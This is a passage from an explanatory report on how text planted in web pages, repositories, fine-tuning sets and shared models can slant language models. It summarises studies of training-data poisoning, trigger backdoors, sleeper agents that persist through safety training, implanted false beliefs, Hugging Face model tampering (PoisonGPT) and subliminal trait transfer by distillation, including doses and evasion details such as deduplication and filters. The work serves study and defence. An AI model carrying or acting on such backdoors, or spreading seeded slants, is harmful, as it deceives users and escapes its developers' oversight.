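The 0.13% estimate assumes that nobody rewrites the pages. Graf and colleagues tested rewriting separately on pages that had already passed the filters. They inserted four kinds of text and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Cruder insertions mostly disappeared. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetitions in 1.0%. The fourth kind of insertion combined an unsafe answer with a trigger phrase. The answer's content survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger in only 6.7%.

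Rewriting is a much better defence against backdoors than against narratives, because a paraphrase is likely to change the exact string of characters a backdoor usually needs, but a good paraphrase keeps a narrative's meaning. If a developer rewrote every page this way, the chance of a brand claim getting from a random page into the corpus would fall from 0.13% to roughly 0.09%. The researchers asked only for a paraphrase, and an instruction to leave out unsupported claims might remove more brand claims.

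### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Posting comments is a hit-or-miss method because nobody knows in advance which pages a developer will use. Earlier work focused on sources that outsiders can predict developers will use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two weaknesses in how developers obtain such sources.

The first concerns datasets that are lists of web addresses. Many image datasets consist of addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a website's domain name expires, someone else can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses, much as a newcomer could take over an abandoned account name on Hugging Face. At 2023 prices, controlling at least 0.01% of the images in each of the datasets priced cost less than $60 a year.

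The second weakness concerns Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a bad edit stays in a snapshot even if somebody reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues used the public record of edits to estimate that well-timed changes to 6.5% of English articles could have entered the snapshot. For other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

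The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already exploited expired domains. They checked two image datasets and found no evidence of it.

Six of the datasets now come with fingerprints of the original images, and the most popular download program can check them. But this check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the study had no fingerprints. The researchers also told Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, about the snapshot problem and proposed remedies, such as taking articles in random order or holding a snapshot back until moderators have had time to correct it. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness.

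Neither weakness matters as much for a large English text corpus as for the datasets in the study. Common Crawl distributes the pages themselves, so buying an expired domain today can't change last year's archive, although it could affect the next crawl. Wikipedia also makes up a far smaller share of training data than it once did. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together supply 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Datasets in other languages tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

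### Code repositories and their documentation

Developers also train models on public code repositories, where programmers store and share a project's files. GitHub code made up 6.9% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Ai2 collected 137 billion tokens of it and used 409 billion in the mix, so the model trained on this material about three times on average. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the code for an earlier Ai2 model, OLMo 2, came from StarCoder, a collection drawn from GitHub repositories with permissive licences.

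A repository contains plenty of ordinary prose, including README files, code comments, docstrings (short explanations of what a piece of code does) and sometimes whole manuals. Collections of code can include all of this text, and a web crawler may separately pick up the GitHub page that displays a README.

Docstrings can have a particularly direct effect on models that learn to summarise code. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) describes CodeSearchNet, a dataset that pairs code from popular GitHub projects with its docstrings. Such a model receives the code and learns to produce the docstring, so a volunteer's sentence becomes the correct answer. According to the paper, an outsider might exploit this by contributing to a popular project, making a new one look popular, or passing on an altered copy of the dataset. The first is harder than uploading a file to a hub, because maintainers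 normally review contributions to a well-known project.

Laboratory experiments confirm that text in docstrings can affect a model trained on it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) covers two attacks that hid insecure code in the docstrings of training examples, and calls them highly effective. But the researchers put the altered examples into the training data themselves, so the results don't measure how often such text would reach a training corpus from a public repository.

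Other research on repositories looks for text aimed at coding agents, AI systems that read a project's files while working on it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a scan of the READMEs of 250,000 repositories created during one week in October 2026. The scan found plenty of hidden text but no attacks, which according to the paper are concentrated in prominent projects. Such attacks are closer to retrieval than to training, since the hidden text is meant to influence an agent when the agent reads it. The scan also wouldn't detect seeding in a README's visible text.

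The nearest thing to a real case is a theft in November 2024, after a man asked ChatGPT for a program to buy tokens on a cryptocurrency platform. The program sent his digital wallet's private key to a fraudulent service, and he lost about $2,500. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fraudsters had spread documentation for their service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers use. The real platform had no official service of this kind, so little reliable text competed with the fake documentation, a gap that researchers call a data void. But nobody has shown that ChatGPT learned the fraudulent service's address in training.

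Chen and colleagues then tested whether this was an isolated accident. They collected 28,570 scam pages that were still online and had language models turn their contents into ordinary-looking programming requests. Four models released in 2024 or early 2025 answered the requests without using search tools, and 4.24% of the programs they wrote contained an address that scam detectors flagged. The researchers also gave seven other models, released in 2025, 1,377 requests that had produced such addresses from all four earlier models. The seven models produced scam addresses for 12.9% to 47.3% of these requests. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose the hardest cases, so they don't show how often a programmer would encounter the problem.

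The four original models came from three companies, and all of them produced addresses from the same 2,029 scam domains. The most natural explanation is that the companies trained on some of the same web text. However, 342 of the 1,377 selected requests already contained a scam address or domain, and in other cases a model may have made up an address based on the name of a service. Even where a model learned an address in training, the source could have been a README, a forum post or the scam site itself. The study doesn't trace any answer to a particular document. For repositories, the evidence is therefore limited to laboratory experiments and one suggestive anecdote, with no confirmed case of planted text changing a released model through training.

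## How much seeded material does it take to change a model's answers?

The best-known figure, 250 documents, comes from an experiment in making models write nonsense. Other researchers have instead tried to change a model's preferences, political leanings or factual claims. Their results depend on how much other text covers the subject and on what further training the model receives.

### Where the figure of 250 comes from

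In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on about 260 billion tokens. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 runs.

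A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The intended result was a model that writes normally until it encounters the trigger and then produces gibberish. To test this, the researchers had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

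perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text, about twenty times the share, but the effect was similar.

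Earlier researchers usually expressed the amount of poison as a percentage. Souly and colleagues cite work from 2024 that set it at 0.1% of the pretraining data. For the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment, that would have been 260 million tokens, over 600 times as many as they needed. If the number of documents matters rather than the percentage, poisoning a large model is much more practical than it once seemed. However, the experiment didn't reach the scale of current models. Even Olmo 3 had over twenty times as much pretraining text as the largest model they tested.

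This is weak evidence about narratives, which, unlike a rare trigger, have to compete with other text on the same subject. Training a model to produce gibberish is also easier than training it to favour one coherent account over another, because the model only has to stop writing sensibly. The researchers measured this effect in base models, before any post-training, and left open whether more complex behaviours would need more data.

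### A preference between rival companies

Graf and colleagues' experiment with promoted brands is much closer to narrative seeding. They chose three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one company, giving reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. One answer, for example, is that pilots prefer flying Boeing's planes. They put 40 of the 60 into the training data and kept the other 20 for testing.

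They trained models of five sizes on ordinary web text, using about 40 tokens per parameter, with seeded material making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then turned each model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on conversations about safety and general topics, none of which contained seeded material.

A model's score is how often it assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The clean models scored between 51% and 57%, so the table gives the difference, in percentage points, between a seeded model and a clean one of the same size.

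| Parameters | Base, 0.001% seeded | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Assistant, 0.001% seeded | Assistant, 0.01% | Assistant, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

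At the highest seeding rate, the largest model's answers shifted by 19.0 points, but only 2.6 points of that shift remained after fine-tuning. It is hard to tell whether the remainder is a real effect, because the test used only 20 questions per pair of companies and a hundredfold increase in seeded text raised the fine-tuned model's shift only from 2.3 to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, so the slant faded more in larger models.

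The results above come from passages laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. Passages without the user and assistant labels, which look more like ordinary web comments, worked almost as well on the largest base model (+18.2 points), but the slant disappeared after fine-tuning (−0.3 points).

The amounts are also larger than the percentages suggest. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 52 million. Forty passages of about 50 tokens each contain only 2,000 tokens, so the model must have trained on each passage roughly 26,000 times. At the lowest rate, it still trained on each one about 260 times. In a real pipeline, deduplication would remove nearly all of these copies, so a seeder would need a great many differently worded passages to reach the same volume.

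The test measured which of two prepared sentences was more probable, and a model may give one a slightly higher probability without ever writing either. So even a 19-point shift doesn't mean that a chatbot would recommend Boeing 19% more often.

### Slanted examples in post-training

Far fewer examples seem to suffice in post-training. In 2023 Wan and colleagues reported that 100 poisoned examples could make a model treat a chosen word or phrase as negative, according to Souly and colleagues. The models were from the now-old T5 family, and the largest had 11 billion parameters.

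In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) studied political slant more directly. They collected about 6,000 questions on six subjects in US politics, including immigration, race and the economy. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each, with instructions not to name the political side. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side on one subject.

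To measure the result, they had GPT-4 label the models' new answers as left, right or neutral, and calculated a score:

S = (share of right-leaning answers) − (share of left-leaning answers)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Both models moved in the intended direction, usually on the other subjects as well as the one in the training data. For example, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly to the right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race.

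Smaller amounts also worked on Llama-2-7B, but the effect depended on the subject and the direction. A hundred left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality pushed its score on the economy and race close to −1, and a hundred right-leaning ones moved it clearly to the right. On immigration, where the model started out fairly neutral, a hundred left-leaning answers moved it to about −0.7, but a hundred right-leaning ones had a negligible effect.

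The researchers also mixed 1,000 slanted answers into Alpaca, the set of 52,000 general examples, so that about one example in fifty was slanted. The model's answers still showed a strong slant. Training on Alpaca alone had already moved the model somewhat to the left, so anyone measuring the effect of added material needs a comparison model trained on the same data without it.

To check whether the models had only picked up phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan, Chen and colleagues also gave them the 62 questions of the Political Compass, a public test written by people, and found shifts in the same directions. A bigger problem is that they collected answers by prompting the models for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology". Ordinary users rarely ask for that, so the scores may overstate the slant they would encounter.

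Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested smaller shares in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. Of the 5,000 examples in each training set, between 0.5% and 2% (25 to 100 examples) were hostile answers about Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News presenter. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score on held-out questions about him. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, but not the fine-tuned GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

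The other examples in each set were fragments of books, which presumably contained little or nothing about Biden, so almost nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the hostile answers. The test questions also came from the same set of 150 as the training questions. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a model picks up a slant from uncontested examples, which is a favourable case for a seeder.

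Bowen and colleagues also tested 24 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and larger ones generally learned the slant faster. The trend was modest. Their fitted line implies a difference of about 0.15 between the smallest and largest models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among Google's Gemma-2 models, however, larger versions learned less of the slant.

In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3 on a range of positions from progressive left to conservative right, instead of a simple left-right split. The training tasks included completing manifestos and interpreting bills in Congress. Fine-tuning shifted the models considerably, while explicit prompts asking for an ideology made only small differences. This supports the earlier findings, but none of these studies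 of political slant used a model released after 2024, so they are limited evidence about current assistants, which undergo much more extensive post-training.

### Teaching a model a false fact

A narrative usually contains factual claims, and researchers have studied how to make a model adopt a false one. Anthropic researchers described a method called synthetic document fine-tuning in April 2025. A language model writes many documents that present the claim as true, such as news reports and textbook passages, and the researchers then train another model on them as if they were more pretraining text. They want to find out whether developers can control what a model treats as true, which could be useful for safety.

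Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deep the resulting beliefs go. "Belief" here means that the model uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims in four categories:

- Events after the model's training data ends, for example that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
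- Conceivable but false events from the period that the data covers, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical errors, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.
- Blatant errors, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

Most tests trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Other tests used 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The false claim typically began to appear in the model's answers between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens, though blatantly false claims needed more.

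A smaller collection of documents, repeated more often, worked about as well for the more plausible claims. But for a blatant error about computer code, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced agreement from 80% to 50%, with the same total amount of training.

These models also used the claim when they weren't asked about it directly. A model trained on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven and when it roughly estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. Training on paraphrases of a single description produced similar answers to direct questions but had much less effect on tasks like these. A seeder who wants a model to reason from a narrative, and not just recite it, therefore seems to need documents that differ in more than their wording.

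Slocum and colleagues then challenged the beliefs. They told the model it had recently trained on something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Most of the false claims survived, apart from some of the blatant ones. A model that used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When the researchers put a claim only in the prompt, however, the model often abandoned it under pressure.

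More reasoning hardly changed agreement with the false claims either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on six of the claims and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. In one case it wrote that 350°F is the common advice and then chose 450°F anyway.

Later work agrees that the method is useful but unreliable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes that the method sometimes implants a belief and sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a variant that trains a model to believe whatever facts its prompt lists. The resulting beliefs were easier to overturn in conversation than those of 25 comparison models, each trained in the usual way on 10,000 documents about one false fact.

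*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on documents falsely stating that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban. That claim is close to a political narrative, but most of the false claims in this line of research concern isolated facts. Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test larger systems of belief or value judgements. A claim that one side of a war is in the right might be easier or harder to implant than one about a baking temperature.

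The figure of 2,000 to 10,000 documents isn't a threshold for seeding the web. At the 0.13% inclusion probability for comments, getting that many included would take about 1.5 million to 7.7 million attempts, and comments are much shorter than these documents. The researchers added their documents at the end of training, where they made up half of the material. In a pretraining corpus, the same documents would be a tiny fraction of the text, and post-training would follow.

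### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

Souly and colleagues also trained a partly trained version of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. The attack took more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the weights. The researchers suspect that success depends on the number of separate adjustments that include poisoned examples.

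Fine-tuning gave similar results. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and fitted a formula to the success rate:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The exact numbers aren't reliable, since the researchers warn that other formulas would fit the data too, but a hundredfold increase in clean data evidently made little difference. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the weights, mattered more. In a test with GPT-3.5, lowering it raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90.

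All of these tests used triggers. Graf and colleagues' table allows a similar check for preferences, because multiplying each model's training tokens by the seeded share gives the amount of seeded text. The 65-million-parameter model at the 0.01% share and the 709-million-parameter model at the 0.001% share both trained on somewhat under 300,000 seeded tokens. Their base versions shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the share differed tenfold. With 2.6 to 2.9 million seeded tokens, the same two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The amount of seeded text therefore predicts the shift in base models much better than the share does.

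The model with more clean text was also larger, which weakens the comparison. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, and this may have offset the dilution.

Some evidence appears to suggest that the share of false material matters more than the count, but it doesn't separate the two. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports an experiment that continued the pretraining of existing models on false versions of facts they already knew, such as the name of the object that ice hockey players hit. The models preferred the false version in 5–9% of cases at a poison ratio of 0.1, and in 27–33% at a ratio of 0.5. If the length of training stays the same, a higher ratio also means more false statements, so either could explain the rise. The models' preferences on individual facts also tended to flip suddenly instead of changing gradually, so it is risky to extrapolate from a small dose to a larger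 one.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which the effect of poison scales differently under different conditions. Its main experiments test for general damage by adding gibberish or unexpected French translations to the training data, then measuring how well the models predict clean text. A model could learn a false claim about one company without predicting ordinary text any worse, so these results don't settle how much material it takes to seed a narrative.

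Anyone assessing a dataset needs to know both the number of seeded examples and their share of the total. The fictional home-repair dataset contained forty answers recommending Tarnwick heat pumps out of 20,000. That count is within the range that Bowen and colleagues found effective, but the share is below their lowest rate. A reviewer who dismissed the forty answers because they are only 0.2% of the rows would be relying on the less informative figure.

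### What later training removes

Later training can weaken a planted behaviour without targeting it, as it did in Graf and colleagues' larger models. The clean conversations may have taught the models to answer more cautiously in general, although the experiment doesn't show the cause.

Backdoors are less predictable. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

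Training aimed directly at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. The researchers had taught GPT-3.5 to switch to German after a trigger. Training it on a hundred German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. However, a developer can only write such examples after working out what kind of behaviour needs correcting, so someone who doesn't suspect a slant about heat pumps has no reason to write balanced examples about them.

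Other results are less reassuring. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which pretraining backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived later fine-tuning, while backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests mostly did not. They also cite Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors. Those backdoors persisted through safety training, particularly in larger models, though the researchers had planted them by fine-tuning rather than during pretraining.

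Larger models may adapt more readily to whatever they are trained on last, which would explain why they look more vulnerable in one experiment and less vulnerable in another. Bowen and colleagues put the slanted data last, and their larger models picked up the slant faster than smaller ones. Graf and colleagues ended with clean conversations, which removed more of the slant from larger models. However, the two experiments used different methods and ranges of model size.

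If so, slanted material has an advantage in a post-training dataset, because less training follows it. Chen and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues measured their models straight after the slanted fine-tuning, so their figures don't reflect any preference training that a developer might do next. Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs persisted when they challenged their models in conversation, but conversation leaves the weights unchanged, and those beliefs might still fade with further training.

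### Obscure and well-covered subjects

A simple calculation shows why the same number of documents could have very different effects on different subjects. Suppose that a corpus contains s seeded documents on a question and c others that answer it differently. The seeded share of the relevant text is:

s / (s + c)

For a trigger that appears nowhere else, c is zero and the share is 100%, however large the rest of the corpus becomes. This would explain why Souly and colleagues' 250 documents worked at every size. If 50 other pages assess Tarnwick's heat pumps, 250 seeded pages make up 83% of the relevant text. For a manufacturer with 100,000 independent assessments, the same 250 pages make up about 0.25%. Real training is more complicated, because a model also generalises from related subjects and some documents carry more weight than others. But Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting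 that when claims conflict, which one a model adopts depends partly on how often each appears.

Slocum and colleagues found little sign that models give more weight to reliable sources. They rewrote their documents to credit the false claims to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, and saw no strong effect on how firmly the model adopted the claims. A few good pages may therefore not outweigh many poor ones.

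Their results do show that a model's existing knowledge matters. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim explained nearly 60% of the variation in success between claims on most of their measures. False claims about events after the end of the training data scored high, and no earlier text contradicted them, as may also be true of claims about an obscure subject. But these scores don't show how much the lack of competing text contributed, because the true events were surprising ones, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the original model often already preferred the false version.

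In Graf and colleagues' brand tests, the same quantity of seeded text shifted the base models by about the same amount, even though one had trained on eleven times as much of the web. This result is more puzzling, because Boeing and Airbus are widely discussed and the larger training set presumably contained far more text about them. Part of the reason may be that few pages directly answer the test questions, such as which company's planes pilots prefer. If so, the amount of text that mentions a company is a poor guide to how exposed it is to seeding. Seeded pages could still dominate a narrow question about a famous manufacturer if hardly anyone else has answered it.

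## What happens when a slanted model is shared?

Anyone who has given a model a slant can publish it, and the slant may then spread to models built from its weights (derivatives) or trained on text it generates (distillation). Slanting a finished model doesn't necessarily take thousands of documents, because editing software can change a single fact directly in the weights.

### A false fact in a working model

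The best-known demonstration is *PoisonGPT* (2023), in which Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used ROME, a published method that adjusts part of a model's weights to replace one factual association with another. The edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, but its answer to another question still looked correct.

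They then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which is EleutherAI without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, they warned visitors on the page that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research. They didn't mention that they had rigged it to give false information. Hugging Face disabled the page after they publicly admitted that the model was malicious.

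Huynh and Hardouin tested both versions on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, and found a difference in accuracy of only 0.1%. This isn't surprising, since the edit had nothing to do with toxic language. A history quiz that covered the edited fact would have revealed the change, but no benchmark covers every fact, and someone who downloads a model doesn't know which one to check.

The demonstration covers a single fact in a model that is now very old. Huynh and Hardouin don't report that anyone used the altered model unknowingly, and they didn't test whether the edit would survive fine-tuning. They were also promoting their own product for certifying where models come from.

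### Official positions in Chinese models

The clearest real examples of slant in widely shared models concern Chinese politics. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

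Slanted answers can be fairly rare. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

The gap between languages was wider for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with an average of about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Anyone who tests a derivative of such a model only in English could miss most of the slant.

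CAISI is not neutral about China. Its announcement about DeepSeek quotes the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". However, the think tank CEPA reports that three European assessments also found official Chinese positions in these models' answers. In one of them, Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that DeepSeek left out key information and inserted propaganda when answering questions about Estonian security. The European testers may not be neutral about China either, but they reached similar conclusions separately.

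*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that DeepSeek's official app runs censorship filters on the company's servers, separate from the model, that interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A developer who downloads the weights of DeepSeek-R1 avoids these filters but still gets any refusals and party-line answers the model learned in training.

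CAISI tested the original models, so its results don't show how much of the slant remains after somebody else fine-tunes them. If a company trains a Chinese model further on accounting questions, nothing in the new data contradicts the model's output about Taiwan, so the slant may well persist. But it may also fade, as the brand preferences did in Graf and colleagues' models. The question matters to companies that build on Chinese models. Cursor, which makes coding software, drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, as Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

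### R1 1776 and declared slant

Further training can change a model's political answers when that is its purpose. The search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove Chinese censorship and released the result as R1 1776, apparently named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. Experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a classifier to find text about them in several languages. It used the classifier to pick out 40,000 prompts, then fine-tuned the model on selected questions and answers.

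Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776* describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and language models judged whether answers were evasive or overly sanitised. Perplexity reports that the model did as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes another group that identified the weights most closely associated with censorship and removed them. That group reported that the edited model answered sensitive questions and largely kept its benchmark scores.

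Perplexity calls its model "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but its tests mainly measure whether the model answers, and a model can answer every question and still favour one side. Perplexity doesn't explain in the model card who wrote the new answers or how it checked them, so a developer would need to test for a slant in the opposite direction too.

R1 1776 is a fine-tune with an openly political purpose, and people built on it. In November 2025 its page listed 57,030 downloads over the previous month, along with 11 fine-tunes, 12 compressed copies, one adapter and one merge made from the model. These counts don't show how many people used the model or whether they chose it for its politics.

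The important difference between R1 1776 and PoisonGPT is what a developer can find out before using them. Perplexity declared which subjects it had retrained the model on, so a developer who disagrees with the aim can choose another model or test it on those subjects. PoisonGPT's makers concealed the change, and developers couldn't tell from the "for research" warning what to look for. But nobody can tell from a declared purpose how large the slant is, and the declaration can easily get lost as model cards get shorter from a parent model to the models derived from it.

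### Training on another model's text

A slanted model can also influence models that share none of its weights, because smaller models are now commonly built by distillation, which trains them on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned several smaller models from other developers on worked reasoning written by its R1 model. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports that many open projects followed, publishing large sets of difficult questions with answers from a stronger model.

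In another kind of distillation, the student writes the text and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. This gives the student more information, but the developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities. Training on the teacher's text matters more for a seeder, because anyone can upload a file of text.

If a model that favours Tarnwick's heat pumps writes a home-repair dataset, some answers will probably recommend Tarnwick. A developer could remove every example that mentions the company, but under some conditions a model trained on another model's text can acquire its preference even when the text has nothing to do with that preference.

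### Subliminal learning

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning. Their main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student.

1. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message. It told the teacher to love owls and think about them all the time.
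2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, and collected 30,000 responses.
3. A filter removed every response that was not in the right numerical format, which eliminated between 23% and 38% of them. The researchers kept a random 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on those numbers, without the instruction about owls.
5. They asked this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

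The model named owls 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The preference also increased for the other animals and trees in the main experiment. It did not increase when the students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction or from one that preferred a different animal.

Harmful behaviour can pass from teacher to student, as harmless preferences do. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure computer code, which also made it give harmful answers on other subjects. The filter removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from that model's number sequences. A student trained on the filtered sequences still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for the control students. Students also picked up harmful behaviour from the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems,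 even after another model had screened out anything suspicious.

Cloud and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the numbers contained a subtle reference to owls that the filter missed. A language model couldn't identify the trait from the data any better than chance. Showing the student the same examples in its prompt, without training on them, had no effect. Most importantly, the preference did not reliably pass to students that came from a different starting model, even though different models should be able to read a hidden reference to owls equally well.

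### Why the starting model matters

A teacher model normally passes its preferences to a student only if both start from the same weights or from closely matched models. In tests with four OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other. An OpenAI developer has said that these two share a starting point. Preferences did not reliably pass between GPT-4.1 nano and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B.

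Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain the condition. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights. The teacher takes one small training step, Δθ_T, which reduces some loss, for example one that is lower when the model prefers owls. The student then takes one step, Δθ_S, to imitate the teacher's outputs on any data at all. If the teacher's step is small enough:

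Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≥ 0

The dot is an inner product, which is positive when two changes point in broadly the same direction. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change. Unless the product is zero, a small step also makes the student slightly better at the teacher's task, which here is preferring owls. Since the two models differ only by the teacher's step, imitating the teacher tends to reproduce that step.

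If the student and teacher start from different weights, the student mostly learns to resemble the teacher as it was before it acquired its new preference. That preference has only a small influence on the student's update, and the influence won't necessarily push the student toward the preference.

The theorem covers a single training step with access to the teacher's full output, whereas the experiments used many steps and filtered text. In a simpler experiment that comes closer to the theorem's conditions, the researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student trained only to match those extra outputs, on images of random noise, could then recognise digits with high accuracy. This worked when the student shared the teacher's starting weights and, to a lesser extent, when the researchers had first trained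 it to imitate the teacher's initial state.

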